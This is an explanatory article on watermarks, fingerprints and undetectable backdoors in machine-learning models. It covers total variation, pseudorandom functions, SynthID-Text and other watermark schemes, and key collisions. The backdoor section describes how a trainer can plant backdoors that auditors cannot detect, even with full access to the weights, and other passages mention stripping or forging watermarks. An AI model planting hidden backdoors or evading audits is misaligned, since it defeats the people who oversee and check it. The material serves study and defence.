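# Changes to a Model That Leave Its Outputs the Same: Watermarks, Fingerprints and Undetectable Backdoors

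## What it means for a change to be invisible in the outputs

A language model is a program that takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to every possible continuation. Watermarks, fingerprints and backdoors are changes to such a model or to the procedure that draws answers from it. A watermark lets its maker recognise text the model produced. A fingerprint identifies a particular model or the company that trained it. A backdoor lets whoever planted it secretly change the model's output on chosen inputs.

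Many of these changes leave traces in the outputs. Some watermarks favour half of the vocabulary, and a patient user can notice the preference. Other changes leave no trace that a user could find. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) constructs backdoors of this kind for classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into categories. *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models* (Christ, Gunn and Zamir, 2023) constructs watermarks of this kind for text.

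If everything an observer receives from a model has exactly the same distribution before and after a change, no test the observer runs can detect the change better than chance. Any such test is a calculation on that material, perhaps with some added randomness, so it returns "altered" as often for the untouched model as for the altered one. The maker of a watermark can still detect it in the same text because the maker's test uses something the observer lacks, such as a secret key. "Undetectable" therefore means little unless one states who is looking, what they have access to and how much computing power they have.

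### Sampling and seeds

Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Christ and colleagues define a language model as a deterministic algorithm that takes the prompt and the tokens produced so far and returns a list of probabilities for the next token. All the randomness comes from a separate procedure, the sampler, which draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. This repeats until the sampler draws a special token that marks the end of the response.

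The sampler needs a random number to choose each token. The simplest method lays the tokens' probabilities end to end along a line from 0 to 1, draws a number u uniformly from that range, and outputs the token whose segment contains u. If word A has probability 0.7 and word B has probability 0.3, a u below 0.7 gives A and any other u gives B. Other rules, such as Gumbel-max sampling, turn random numbers into tokens differently but give each token the same probability.

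Computers rarely use truly random numbers to sample a model's response. Instead, a generator expands a starting value, called the seed, into a long list of numbers that look random. Anyone who has the seed, the generator and the model's probabilities can repeat the draws and get the same response. To everyone else, it looks like any other response the model could have given.

A model's output distribution is the set of probabilities it assigns to each possible response to each prompt. This distribution does not depend on where the random number u comes from, as long as u is uniform and successive draws are independent. An operator can therefore switch to another source of random numbers that meets these conditions without changing any of the probabilities.

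### Total variation distance

How different are two distributions? The usual measure is total variation distance. For distributions P and Q over the same set of responses,

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|,

where the sum runs over all responses x. The same number is also the largest difference in probability that P and Q give to any event, and this second reading explains its importance. A distinguisher is any procedure that tries to tell an altered model from an unaltered one. Whatever it computes along the way, it ends by answering "altered" for some set of responses and "unaltered" for the rest. P and Q cannot disagree about the probability of that set by more than TV(P, Q). So the distance caps the advantage of every distinguisher, including one with unlimited computing power. Someone who receives a single response, with even odds that it came from either model, guesses correctly with probability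 at most ½ + ½ TV(P, Q).

Suppose a change moves the probability of word A from 0.70 to 0.72. The distance is 0.02, and the best possible guess at which model produced a single word is right 51% of the time. With about 8,400 independent answers, counting the A's distinguishes the two models with an error rate of roughly 2%. If the distance is exactly zero, no number of independent answers can distinguish them.

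A change is statistically undetectable when the distance between the original and changed distributions is zero or small enough to accept. This measure applies to whole models as well as to responses. Training involves random choices, so honest and dishonest training procedures each produce a distribution over possible sets of weights. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) describes a backdoor for which these two distributions are close. The distance between them shrinks as the network's first layer compresses its input more strongly.

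Their gap is small but not zero, and they describe an efficient test that detects a faint trace of the planting. But a client who buys one model has only one draw from the distribution over models, which is little evidence. The client can expose a small bias in a model's answers with 8,400 repetitions, but can't repeat the test across models that way unless the same trainer delivers a great many of them.

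### Observers with limited computing power

Cryptography usually settles for less than statistical closeness. Two distributions are computationally indistinguishable if no efficient algorithm can tell samples of one from samples of the other. In symbols, for every efficient algorithm D,

|Pr(D(X) = 1) − Pr(D(Y) = 1)| ≤ negl(n),

where X comes from one distribution and Y from the other. The number n is a security parameter, which one can think of as the length of the key. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n. "Negligible", the negl(n) on the right, means that the quantity eventually falls below 1/n, 1/n² and every other inverse power of n. The two definitions fit together, because an efficient observer can repeat a test only so many times, and a negligible advantage stays negligible after that many repetitions. A change that meets this standard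 is computationally undetectable.

An undetectable change cannot lower the quality of a model's answers in a way that an efficient test could measure, because that test would then distinguish the altered model from the original. Christ and colleagues draw this conclusion for watermarked text, and Goldwasser and colleagues draw it for the accuracy of a backdoored classifier.

The main tool for building such changes is the pseudorandom function, a keyed function F_k whose values look random to any efficient observer without the key k. The comparison is with a truly random function f, which amounts to an endless table of independent random entries. An algorithm D may query one of the two as often as its running time allows, without knowing which it has:

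|Pr(D answers 1 when querying F_k) − Pr(D answers 1 when querying f)| ≤ negl(n).

A random function and F_k both return the same value when an input repeats, so their values serve as fresh random numbers only as long as no input repeats.

Pseudorandom functions exist exactly if one-way functions exist. A one-way function is easy to compute and hard to reverse. Formally, for a randomly chosen x and every efficient algorithm A,

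Pr(f(A(f(x))) = f(x)) ≤ negl(n).

Someone given f(x) will almost never find an input that produces it. Multiplying two large primes is the textbook candidate for such a function, because nobody has published a fast way for ordinary computers to recover the primes from the product.

The existence of one-way functions is still an assumption. They do not exist if P = NP, which would mean that a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. In late November, Basu and Sabin (2026) reported in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous* that the P = NP question was still open and that most computer scientists expect P ≠ NP. They also reported that no one had publicly shown that AI could break widely used encryption.

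The surrounding mathematics is moving fast, however. *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (Aaronson, 2026) discusses OpenAI's proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4. Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, had never expected such a lower bound to be much easier to prove than P ≠ NP. Basu and Sabin quote him as "virtually certain" that AI labs have unpublished cryptographic results.

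Computational undetectability always depends on the assumption that certain problems are hard to solve. A proof of P ≠ NP would not be enough to justify that assumption for cryptography, because it would show only that some instances of certain problems are hard, while a one-way function has to be hard to reverse on random instances. A fast method for solving one particular problem could expose the constructions that rely on it without affecting the others.

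### An example with two words

Suppose that at each of twenty points in a response, a model chooses word A with probability 0.7 and word B with probability 0.3. An ordinary sampler takes a number u from a random generator and outputs A when u is below 0.7. The operator now changes only the source of u, using a pseudorandom function to set u_j = F_k(j) for the j-th choice, where k is a secret key.

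An outsider who reads the response sees A about 70% of the time and finds no pattern in the order. The key holder, who also knows the probabilities, computes the twenty values of u and predicts every word correctly.

An unrelated text, produced without the key, is unlikely to match twenty predictions in a row. If it follows the same probabilities, a word agrees with its prediction when both are A, with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, or when both are B, with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. The probability of agreement is therefore 0.58 for each word and 0.58²⁰, or about one in 54,000, for twenty in a row.

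This evidence is weaker when the model's output is more predictable. If A had a probability of 0.99, an unrelated text would agree with each prediction about 98% of the time, and with all twenty about two thirds of the time. A response that the model gives with certainty cannot carry this kind of mark because, as Christ and colleagues point out, any change to it would be visible.

The key holder often does not know the probabilities, because they depend on the prompt, and a teacher checking an essay has only the essay. Christ and colleagues use a score that needs only the text and the key. Each A scores ln(1/u) and each B scores ln(1/(1 − u)). An unrelated text averages 1 point per word. In text from the altered sampler, A's occur at low values of u and B's at high ones, which raises the average in this example to about 1.61. Over twenty words that is roughly 32 points against 20, and an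 unrelated text reaches 32 a little less than once in a hundred times. This is far weaker evidence than one in 54,000, so a detector without the probabilities needs a longer text.

We can show in two steps why the outsider cannot notice the change. First, suppose the operator had used a secret list of twenty truly random numbers. Each choice would then be A with probability exactly 0.7, independently of the others. The total variation distance from ordinary sampling would be zero, so no observer of that one response could detect the change, whatever their computing power.

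Now suppose we replace the list with F_k. If an efficient outsider could notice the replacement, an attacker could use that outsider to break the pseudorandom function. The attacker would feed the sampler numbers from either the list or F_k, show the outsider the response, and give the outsider's answer as their own. By definition, no efficient attack can break a pseudorandom function this way, so no such outsider exists.

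The second step weakens the protection from statistical to computational, because twenty numbers generated from a short key are not truly random. If the key has 128 bits, a searcher with unlimited computing power could try all 2¹²⁸ keys and keep those that reproduce the text. A wrong key reproduces each word with probability about 0.58, so after about 163 such words the searcher should expect fewer than one wrong key to remain, along with the right key.

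The example also works with more than two words. Christ and colleagues encode each token as a string of binary digits and make one yes-or-no choice per digit. GPT-4's vocabulary of 100,277 tokens needs about 17 choices per token.

### What an observer can examine

The outsider in the example had only black-box access, which means being able to query a model and see its outputs, but nothing more. White-box access means having the full description of the model, including all its weights. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) counts the training data as part of that description. It also explains that hiding from a white-box observer is strictly harder, because such an observer can run every black-box test and also examine the internals. Security researchers often use the two terms to describe an attacker's access, but here they describe the access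 of the person searching for the backdoor, as they do in the work of Goldwasser and colleagues.

Goldwasser and colleagues also define a weaker observer, who learns only averages such as the model's accuracy on a set of test cases. Someone who judges a model by its published benchmark scores is in roughly this position. Christ and colleagues give the observer more access in their definition of an undetectable watermark, which keeps only the key secret. The observer can query the model for next-token probabilities as well as responses, and can choose each prompt based on earlier answers.

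Two models can have different weights and still produce the same outputs. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to convert any neural network into one that has an extra layer but gives exactly the same output on every input. No set of queries can distinguish the two networks, but anyone with both files can tell them apart by counting the layers.

### Four sources of detection

Detection of an altered model can draw on a key, on repeated queries, on the model's internals and history, or on special inputs.

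| Source of detection | What the detector needs | What happens to the outputs | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A key correlated with the outputs | The key, and a text in which the model had real choices | A single response keeps its distribution, averaged over keys | Near-certain answers carry almost no evidence |
| Many queries under one key | Black-box access and repeated prompts | Single responses keep their distribution, but several taken together may not | Christ and colleagues build a watermark that withstands efficient observers even under repeated queries |
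| The weights or the training randomness | The model file, or control over the random numbers used in training | They can stay exactly the same | Even the full weights may reveal nothing, as Goldwasser and colleagues and Bogdanov and colleagues show |
| Inputs that nobody will find by querying | The secret that produces those inputs | They change on a tiny set of inputs | Ordinary testing never reaches that set |

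Repeated queries can reveal a change, as the two-word example shows. Suppose that the operator uses the same key and the same numbering for every response, and that an outsider sends the same prompt twice. The first choice is then the same both times, A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3. An ordinary sampler gives A twice with probability 0.49, B twice with probability 0.09, and a mixed pair with probability 0.42. The total variation distance is zero for one response but 0.42 for the pair, so an outsider without the key can notice the change after a few repetitions.

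Even with access to the weights, a client may be unable to detect tampering. In one construction by Goldwasser and colleagues, the attacker follows the prescribed training algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the algorithm's random numbers. No efficient test of the weights, or even of the random numbers, can detect this, provided that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve. To prevent it, the client has to supply the random numbers or have someone certify how they were generated.

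The backdoor of Bogdanov and colleagues is a secret vector that the trainer can add to any input while barely changing the model's output. An auditor with unlimited computing power could find such a vector by exhaustive search. But honestly trained models of the same design also have such vectors, so finding one would not show that anybody had planted it. The trainer's advantage is knowing a secret that is correlated with the weights, which everyone can examine, just as the watermark's secret is correlated with the text.

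A backdoor that activates only on inputs nobody will find leaves a model's outputs unchanged in a weaker sense than the two-word watermark does. The watermark preserves the distribution of any single response, while the backdoor changes the function itself. On an input that activates the backdoor, the output can be the opposite of the honest model's, in which case the total variation distance on that input is 1, the maximum.

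The change stays hidden because those inputs are rare. In a simple version that Goldwasser and colleagues present first, the backdoor responds only to inputs that fit a random pattern of n bits, and any given input fits with probability 2⁻ⁿ. They suggest a value such as 2,048 for n, which is so large that no test programme could expect to find a match by chance. Someone who reads the weights could still extract the pattern. Their full construction replaces the pattern with a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. An auditor who reads the entire checking procedure still can't compute an input that passes it.

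## Unbiased watermarks: choosing words with secret pseudorandom numbers

Watermarks for real language models extend the two-word example to a vocabulary of many thousands of tokens. In *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024) divide such a scheme into three parts. A generator derives random numbers from a secret key, a sampling rule uses them to pick each token, and a score measures how well a finished text fits those numbers.

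Let P(w) be the model's probability for the next token w, and let ζ stand for the keyed random numbers at that point in the text. For any particular ζ, the sampler draws from a distribution P_ζ that can differ from P. The watermark is unbiased if

E_ζ[P_ζ(w)] = P(w) for every token w,

where E_ζ is the average over all values of ζ, and so over keys. This is the definition in He, Li and colleagues (2026), *Improving the Trade-off Between Watermark Strength and Speculative Sampling Efficiency*. Other researchers call the same property "distortion-free" or "non-distortionary".

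The formula allows a single key to change the probabilities drastically. In the two-word example, every key gives one word a probability of 1. The watermark is still unbiased because 70% of the keys produce A and 30% produce B, and someone without the key cannot tell which kind is in use.

Most schemes compute ζ from the key and the last few tokens, so a detector can recompute it from the text without knowing the prompt. Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text used the last four tokens in its published experiments. If the same four tokens recur, the random numbers do too, and the choices are no longer independent. SynthID-Text therefore switches the watermark off wherever a response repeats an earlier four-token context. This extends the guarantee from single tokens to one whole response, but not to several responses taken together.

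### Gumbel-max sampling

Aaronson proposed the best-known unbiased rule in 2022, while he was working at OpenAI. The key gives every token w in the vocabulary its own number U_w, uniform between 0 and 1. The sampler then outputs the token with the largest value of

U_w^(1/p_w),

where p_w is the model's probability for that token.

The exponent lowers the values of improbable tokens more than those of probable ones. Suppose A has probability 0.7 and receives the number 0.5, while B has probability 0.3 and receives 0.6. A's value is 0.5^(1/0.7), or about 0.37, and B's is 0.6^(1/0.3), or about 0.18. A is chosen despite its lower number. B would have needed a number above 0.74 to be chosen instead.

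To see that A wins exactly 70% of the time, take logarithms. The token with the largest U_w^(1/p_w) is also the one with the smallest

T_w = −ln(U_w)/p_w.

If U_w is uniform, −ln(U_w) follows the exponential distribution with mean 1, which describes the wait for a random event that happens once per unit of time on average. Dividing by p_w gives the wait for an event that happens at rate p_w. The sampler is in effect running a race between alarm clocks, one per token, and the first to ring wins. The probability density for w to ring at time t while every other clock is still silent is

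p_w e^(−p_w t) × Π e^(−p_v t) = p_w e^(−t),

where the product runs over all other tokens v. The exponents combine into −t because the probabilities sum to 1. Integrating over all t gives p_w, which is the probability that the model assigned.

The name comes from an equivalent form of the rule, in which the sampler adds noise from the Gumbel distribution, −ln(−ln U_w), to the logarithm of each word's probability and picks the word with the largest total.

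### Scoring a text without the model

As in the two-word example, the detector needs only the text and the key. For each token, it recomputes that token's number U and adds −ln(1 − U) to a running total.

In a text that has nothing to do with the key, each U is uniform, so each token's score follows the exponential distribution with mean 1 and variance 1. In watermarked text the winning tokens tend to have high numbers. How high depends on p, and the race above gives the exact answer. The density p_w e^(−t) is a product of two factors, one that depends only on the token and one that depends only on the time. The winning time T therefore has the same exponential distribution whichever token wins. Since U = e^(−pT), the winner's number falls below x with probability x^(1/p), and its mean score is

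E[−ln(1 − U)] = ∫₀¹ (1 − x^(1/p))/(1 − x) dx = H(1/p).

H is the harmonic number, which equals 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n for a whole number n. The integral also gives its values between whole numbers. A word of probability 0.5 has a mean score of H(2) = 1.5.

When a text has 64 words, each with probability 0.5, it averages 96 points if it is watermarked and 64 if it is unrelated. The standard deviation of the unrelated total is √64 = 8, so the watermarked average is four standard deviations above chance. About one in 4,600 unrelated texts would score that high by luck. A bell curve would put it at about one in 30,000, but the exponential distribution has a longer upper tail.

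The required length depends steeply on how predictable the words are:

| Probability of each word | Mean score per word | Words needed for four standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2.08 | 14 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 64 |
| 0.9 | 1.07 | about 3,300 |
| 0.99 | 1.006 | about 380,000 |
| 1 | 1 | no number is enough |

A token of probability 1 is chosen whatever its number is, so its score averages 1, as in any unrelated text. Kuditipudi, Thickstun and colleagues (2023) prove a general version of this in *Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models*. If the model was nearly certain of every token, then for any watermark that preserves the distribution, the rates of false alarms and missed detections add up to nearly 1, which is about what blind guessing achieves.

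The table understates how much evidence a real text can carry, because even a fairly predictable model sometimes picks an unlikely word. Suppose every choice is between one word at 0.9 and another at 0.1. The unlikely word appears only a tenth of the time, but it scores H(10) = 2.93 on average and supplies about three quarters of the total evidence. Reaching four standard deviations then takes about 250 words instead of 3,300. Liu, Wan and colleagues (2026) show in *Watermarkable Multi-Draft Speculative Sampling via Poisson Processes* that, in general, the average score per token exceeds 1 by at least π²/6 − 1, or about 0.645, times the entropy of the model's choice, which is the average of −ln p over the possible tokens.

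Watermarks are harder to detect in text from more predictable models. Kuditipudi and colleagues averaged 1 − p over the tokens that three small models produced, and got 0.67 for OPT-1.3B and 0.59 for LLaMA-7B, which only continue a text, but 0.28 for Alpaca-7B, which its makers had trained to follow instructions. For the first two models, 35 tokens were enough to reach a p-value of 0.01 (a one-in-a-hundred chance of a false alarm), even after random edits to 40–50% of the tokens. Only about a quarter of Alpaca's responses reached that level, although their median length was around 100 tokens. Dathathri and colleagues note that larger and more advanced models also tend to be more certain of their words, which makes today's chatbots harder to watermark than these early ones.

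The tolerance for edits came from a different source of random numbers. Kuditipudi and colleagues take the numbers from a long secret list instead of computing them from the preceding tokens, and their detector slides the text along the list to find the best fit. Replacing a token then spoils the evidence only at that position, whereas in a scheme that computes the numbers from the last four tokens, it also spoils the evidence at the next four positions. This search makes detection slower, especially when the list is long.

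### Inverse transform sampling

Kuditipudi and colleagues tested a second sampling rule, a version of the simple method that lays the tokens' probabilities end to end along a line from 0 to 1. The key supplies both the uniform number u and a random order of the whole vocabulary, which sets the order of the segments. A token's segment has length p wherever it lies, so the rule is unbiased for every order.

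The random order is used for detection. The detector has the order but not the probabilities, so it can't compute where the segments begin and end. A low u selects a token near the start of the order and a high u selects one near the end, so u is correlated with the token's position in watermarked text and independent of it in unrelated text. The expected difference between the two kinds of text is proportional to 1 − p, so again a token that was certain to be chosen contributes nothing.

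This rule needed roughly two to three times as many tokens as Gumbel-max to give equally strong evidence, but its key is much smaller. It needs only one number for each position in the text, while Gumbel-max needs one for every token in the vocabulary at each position.

The same line can carry a message. *QuantileMark* (Zhu, Huang and Wan, 2026) cuts it into equal bins, for example four, and draws u only from the bin that stands for the next two bits of the message, such as a user number or a date. If the key shuffles which bits each bin stands for, the output keeps its distribution on average. In the paper's tests on continuing web text, the detector recovered 98.9% of the bits of a 24-bit message from 300 tokens. But it had to run the model again to find the segments, so only a company with access to the model can read the message.

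### Tournament sampling

SynthID-Text uses a third rule. The key assigns every token in the vocabulary a series of random bits, each 0 or 1 with equal probability. In the three-round version that Dathathri and colleagues use as an illustration, the sampler proceeds as follows:

1. It draws eight candidates from the model's distribution. The same token may appear several times.
2. It pairs them at random, and in each pair the token whose first bit is higher goes through. A fair coin settles ties.
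3. The four winners meet in new pairs, which their second bits decide.
4. The third bits decide the final, and the winner becomes the next token.

The published experiments mostly used 30 rounds. A literal tournament of that size would need 2³⁰, or about a billion, candidates for every token, so in practice the program calculates the winner's distribution directly. Let r be the total probability of all tokens whose bit in this round is 1, and let g_w be the bit of token w. One round changes the probability of w from p_w to

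p_w (1 + g_w − r).

A token with bit 1 beats every token with bit 0 and wins half its matches against other tokens with bit 1, so it is chosen with probability p_w(2 − r). A token with bit 0 loses to every token with bit 1 and wins half its matches against other tokens with bit 0, so it is chosen with probability p_w(1 − r).

Each bit is 1 half of the time, so g_w and r both average ½, the bracket averages 1, and the round is unbiased. Each round's bits are independent of those in earlier rounds, so the same argument applies to every round.

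The calculation depends on having exactly two competitors per match. If A has probability 0.7 and B has probability 0.3, A's probability rises to 0.91 when only A has bit 1, falls to 0.49 when only B does, and stays at 0.7 when their bits are equal. The average over the four equally likely combinations of bits is 0.7. With three competitors, the figures are 0.973, 0.343 and 0.7, and the average drops to 0.679. SynthID-Text has an optional setting that uses more than two competitors, which makes the watermark easier to detect but somewhat reduces quality.

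The detector looks up the bits of each token in the text and averages them. Unrelated text should average ½, as with coin flips. *Simultaneous Inference for Watermark Proportions in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) treats the number of ones per token in a 31-round version as the number of heads in 31 tosses. In watermarked text, the winner's bit in a given round averages

½ + ¼(1 − C),

where C is the probability that two independent draws from the distribution entering that round give the same token. If the model is certain, C is 1 and the mark disappears.

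The formula also explains why each additional round adds less. For A and B, C starts at 0.58, and the winner's first bit averages 0.605. The first round tends to make the distribution more lopsided, which raises C to 0.62 on average, so the second bit averages 0.594. *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks* (2026) restates the general theorem, from the supplement to the SynthID-Text paper, that a round always raises the average C unless one word already had probability 1.

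With many rounds, a plain average mixes a few informative bits with many that are close to coin flips. Omidi, Dong and Wang prove in *Google's LLM Watermarking System is Vulnerable to Layer Inflation Attack* that the plain average is vulnerable to added rounds, and they build an attack that exploits this with only black-box access. Google's paper also offers other scores, including one that gives earlier rounds more weight and one that learns from examples of marked and unmarked text. *TextSeal* (2026), which presents a competing watermark, avoids the learned score and uses the weighted one, noting that a false positive in legal or regulatory use can amount to a wrongful accusation.

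Dathathri and colleagues found that tournament watermarks were detected more often than Gumbel-max watermarks in texts of the same length, especially at low temperature, a setting that makes the model's choices more predictable. But a proof by He and colleagues shows that Gumbel-max extracts all the evidence an unbiased watermark can carry, and that the tournament matches it only in the limit of infinitely many rounds. The results are compatible because the proof concerns an ideal detector with access to the model's probabilities, which the detectors in Google's experiments lacked. He and colleagues suggest that Google's learned score may partly make up for this by picking up typical probabilities from its training examples.

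### Red-green watermarks change the probabilities

The red-green watermark, which Kirchenbauer and colleagues introduced in 2023, instead changes the model's probabilities. At each step the sampler uses the key to split the vocabulary into a green list and a red list, then adds a fixed bonus δ to the model's raw score for every green token. This multiplies the odds of a green token against a red one by e^δ. The detector counts green tokens.

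Suppose that the key makes either A or B green with equal probability, and that δ is 2. If A is green, its probability rises from 0.7 to 0.945. If B is green, A's probability falls to 0.24. A's average probability over keys is 0.593 rather than 0.7, so the watermark is biased. An observer without the key could tell the watermarked sampler from the original, with an error rate of about 2%, by counting the A's in roughly 330 independent choices.

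The change also affects quality. Kuditipudi and colleagues cite a finding by the scheme's inventors that even a mild version typically raises perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to a language model, by 5–10%. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, a red-green scheme that carries a 24-bit message raised it from 7.7 to 10.4. In their example, a model gives one token a probability of 0.8, but that token isn't on the favoured list, so the sampler has to push the text towards words to which the model gave low probabilities.

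In *MarkMyWords*, Piet, Sitawarin and colleagues (2023) compared four kinds of watermark on book reports, stories and fake news articles and concluded that provable indistinguishability may be unnecessary. At low temperatures the red-green scheme was the easiest to detect, needing a median of 60 tokens, and they found no measurable loss of quality in ordinary prose. However, another language model graded the quality, and it could have missed subtle changes. The Alpaca experiment of Kuditipudi and colleagues shows why the red-green scheme is easier to detect. It beat their watermark on those predictable answers largely because it made the answers less predictable, whereas an unbiased watermark can only use the randomness already there.

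### SynthID-Text on Gemini and Claude

Dathathri and colleagues tested the unbiased version of SynthID-Text on users of Google's Gemini chatbot. They sent a random fraction of queries to a watermarked model and an equal number to the same model without the watermark, and compared about 20 million responses. Users could give any response a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The thumbs-up rate was 0.01% higher with the watermark and the thumbs-down rate was 0.02% lower, but neither difference was statistically significant.

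Both rates are shares of all the ratings that users gave, so the second figure largely follows from the first. The test is most useful as a check on the engineering. The mathematics guarantees that the average response is as good as before if the pseudorandom numbers behave like random ones, and millions of real conversations are a reasonable way to find out whether they do. But users rate one response at a time, so their ratings can't show whether responses have become more alike. In separate measurements, the researchers found that SynthID-Text reduces the variety between responses, though by less than Gumbel-max does at the same level of detectability.

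In a smaller experiment, people compared marked and unmarked answers to 3,000 questions side by side and showed no significant preference on grammar, relevance, correctness, helpfulness or overall quality. Watermarking with 30 rounds also slowed Google's 7-billion-parameter Gemma model only slightly, from 15.53 to 15.62 milliseconds per token.

Google then switched the watermark on for Gemini. In August 2026 Anthropic announced that its Claude models would also use a version of SynthID-Text. According to Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), it did so because the EU's AI Act has required providers to mark AI-generated content since August 2. About 190 organisations have signed the accompanying code of practice. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that OpenAI is among them.

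By early December the watermark covered Claude models from Opus 3 to Fable 5.2, according to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*. On six of the older models, the watermark may be unreliable if a developer changes the temperature or similar settings. So far, only selected organisations, including regulators, fact-checkers and educational institutions, can use the detector.

Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) raised the concern that press officers who use Claude only to clean up or translate their own drafts could get those drafts marked as AI-written. The way the detection score works suggests that this is more likely with translation. A model that corrects only the commas copies nearly every word with a probability close to 1, and those words score no higher than chance, whereas a model that translates a draft chooses every word. Anthropic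 draws the same distinction, and adds that the detector cannot be used to tell whether Claude wrote a text or heavily edited it.

Short passages, exact facts and most program code carry little or no mark for the same reason. A user can also remove the watermark by rewriting the text or having another model paraphrase it. Dathathri and colleagues list further weaknesses, including attacks in which someone steals the watermark's pattern and uses it to forge marked text. The scheme also can't identify text from companies that don't use it, or from open models whose users can switch it off.

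### Combining watermarks with faster generation

Companies that serve large models often speed them up with speculative sampling. A small draft model proposes several tokens, and the large target model checks them all in one pass, which takes far less time than producing them one by one. Let Q be the draft model's distribution and P the target's. The sampler accepts a proposed token w with probability min(1, P(w)/Q(w)). If it rejects w, it draws a replacement from the tokens that are more likely under P than under Q, choosing each with probability proportional to the difference.

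The output still follows P exactly, because accepted tokens contribute min(P(w), Q(w)) to the probability of w and replacements supply the rest. If the draft model gives A and B probability 0.5 each and the target model gives them 0.7 and 0.3, the sampler accepts every A and 60% of the B's, and replaces the rejected B's with A's. It accepts 80% of proposals overall. In general the acceptance rate is 1 − TV(P, Q), and no method that preserves P can have a higher one.

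Watermarks are hard to combine with this procedure. The key can determine both the draft model's proposal and its possible replacement, but an ordinary random number determines which one is used. The detector then has two possible values of U for each token and no record of which one produced it. Dathathri and colleagues offered one algorithm that keeps the watermark at full strength but may slow generation, and another that keeps the speed but may weaken the watermark. Hu and Huang proved in 2024 that some loss of speed or watermark strength is unavoidable if "full strength" means that, for each key, the output has exactly the distribution it would have had without the draft model.

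He and colleagues replaced this all-or-nothing criterion with a measure of how much the random numbers reveal about the token. For an unbiased watermark, this measure can't exceed the entropy of the model's choice, and it reaches that limit exactly when the numbers completely determine the token. They therefore derived the accept-or-reject number from the key as well, so that the procedure uses no outside randomness. They proved that the resulting watermark is unbiased, has the highest possible acceptance rate and reaches the maximum strength.

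The detector still doesn't have the probabilities, so it can't reconstruct each accept-or-reject decision with certainty. He and colleagues have it estimate each decision from the keyed number. A low number makes acceptance more likely, which suggests that the token came from the draft model. In experiments with 7-billion-parameter models, generation was as fast as with ordinary speculative sampling, and the detector caught more watermarked texts than Google's earlier method. Once the texts reached 200 tokens, it performed nearly as well as a detector given the source of every token.

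Liu and colleagues removed the need for guessing in September 2026. In the basic version of their method, both models run the Gumbel-max race with the same keyed numbers, each using its own probabilities. The sampler always outputs the target model's winner, and the draft model saves time whenever it picks the same word. The text is therefore exactly what the target model would have produced alone, and the detector can apply the usual score. When they swapped the draft model and kept everything else the same, the share of watermarked texts detected changed by at most one percentage point, compared with 6 to 11 points for the method of He and colleagues.

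The drawback is that the two models choose the same token less often when neither can adjust its choice to the other's. The best acceptance rate that such a method can guarantee for every pair of distributions is (1 − TV)/(1 + TV). At a TV of 0.2 this is 67%, against 80% for ordinary speculative sampling. Liu and colleagues compensate by having the draft model propose several alternatives at each step. On a news summarisation task, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model produced 2.8 tokens per pass with two alternatives and 3.4 with eight. The watermark's strength barely changed. The extra bookkeeping still slows their current program slightly.

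## How repeated queries reveal an unbiased watermark

The definition of an unbiased watermark averages over keys, but an operator normally keeps one key for a long time because the detector has to know which keys to test. Repeated prompts can then reveal the watermark, as the two-word example showed.

### Unbiased for one token, one response or many

*Distortion-free Watermarks are not Truly Distortion-free under Watermark Key Collisions* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three properties that often go by the same name. Let P(x) be the original probability of x, P_k(x) its probability under key k, and E_k the average over keys.

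| Property | Their name | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Unbiased for one token | Step-wise distortion-free | E_k[P_k(w)] = P(w) for every next token w |
| Unbiased for one response | Weakly distortion-free | E_k[P_k(x)] = P(x) for every complete response x |
| Unbiased for many responses | Strongly distortion-free | E_k[P_k(x₁) × … × P_k(x_N)] = P(x₁) × … × P(x_N) for any number N of responses |

A sampler that used the same random number twice within a response would be unbiased only for individual tokens. In the two-word example, it would produce only AA or BB, never AB, which should make up 21% of two-word responses. SynthID-Text, which does not apply its watermark at repeated contexts, is unbiased for one response but not for many.

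A short calculation gives the size of the remaining gap. If the same key governs two responses to the same prompt, the probability that they are identical is

E_k[Σ P_k(x)²] = Σ P(x)² + Σ Var_k(P_k(x)),

where the sums run over all responses x, and Var_k is the variance of x's probability from key to key. The first sum on the right is the probability of a match for the unmarked model. The second is zero only if no key changes any probability. In the two-word example it is 0.21 for A plus 0.21 for B, which raises the probability that two one-word answers agree from 0.58 to 1.

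### Key collisions

Wu, Chen and colleagues call it a key collision when the sampler uses the same keyed random numbers more than once. They prove that an unbiased sampling rule stays unbiased over any number of responses as long as no collision occurs. How soon the numbers run out depends on the scheme. A scheme that derives them from the position in the response has one set for each token in the longest response, typically 10,000 to a million. A scheme with a secret list has one set for each entry in the list. A scheme that uses the last four tokens has one set for every possible sequence of four, or about 10²⁰ with GPT-4's vocabulary.

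Responses to the same prompt keep running into the same contexts, even though the last figure sounds inexhaustible. In *SOLO*, Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested the watermark in version 0.30 of vLLM, a program many companies use to run language models. The watermark applies Gumbel-max sampling with four-token contexts. By default, it avoids reusing a context within a response, but not across responses. They asked a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model 600 trivia questions, ten times each. All ten short answers were identical for 99.9% of the questions, compared with 36% without the watermark.

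This matters even to people who have no interest in watermarks, because many applications sample several answers and treat agreement among them as a sign of confidence. With the watermark on, the share of answers that agreed predicted correctness on these questions no better than chance.

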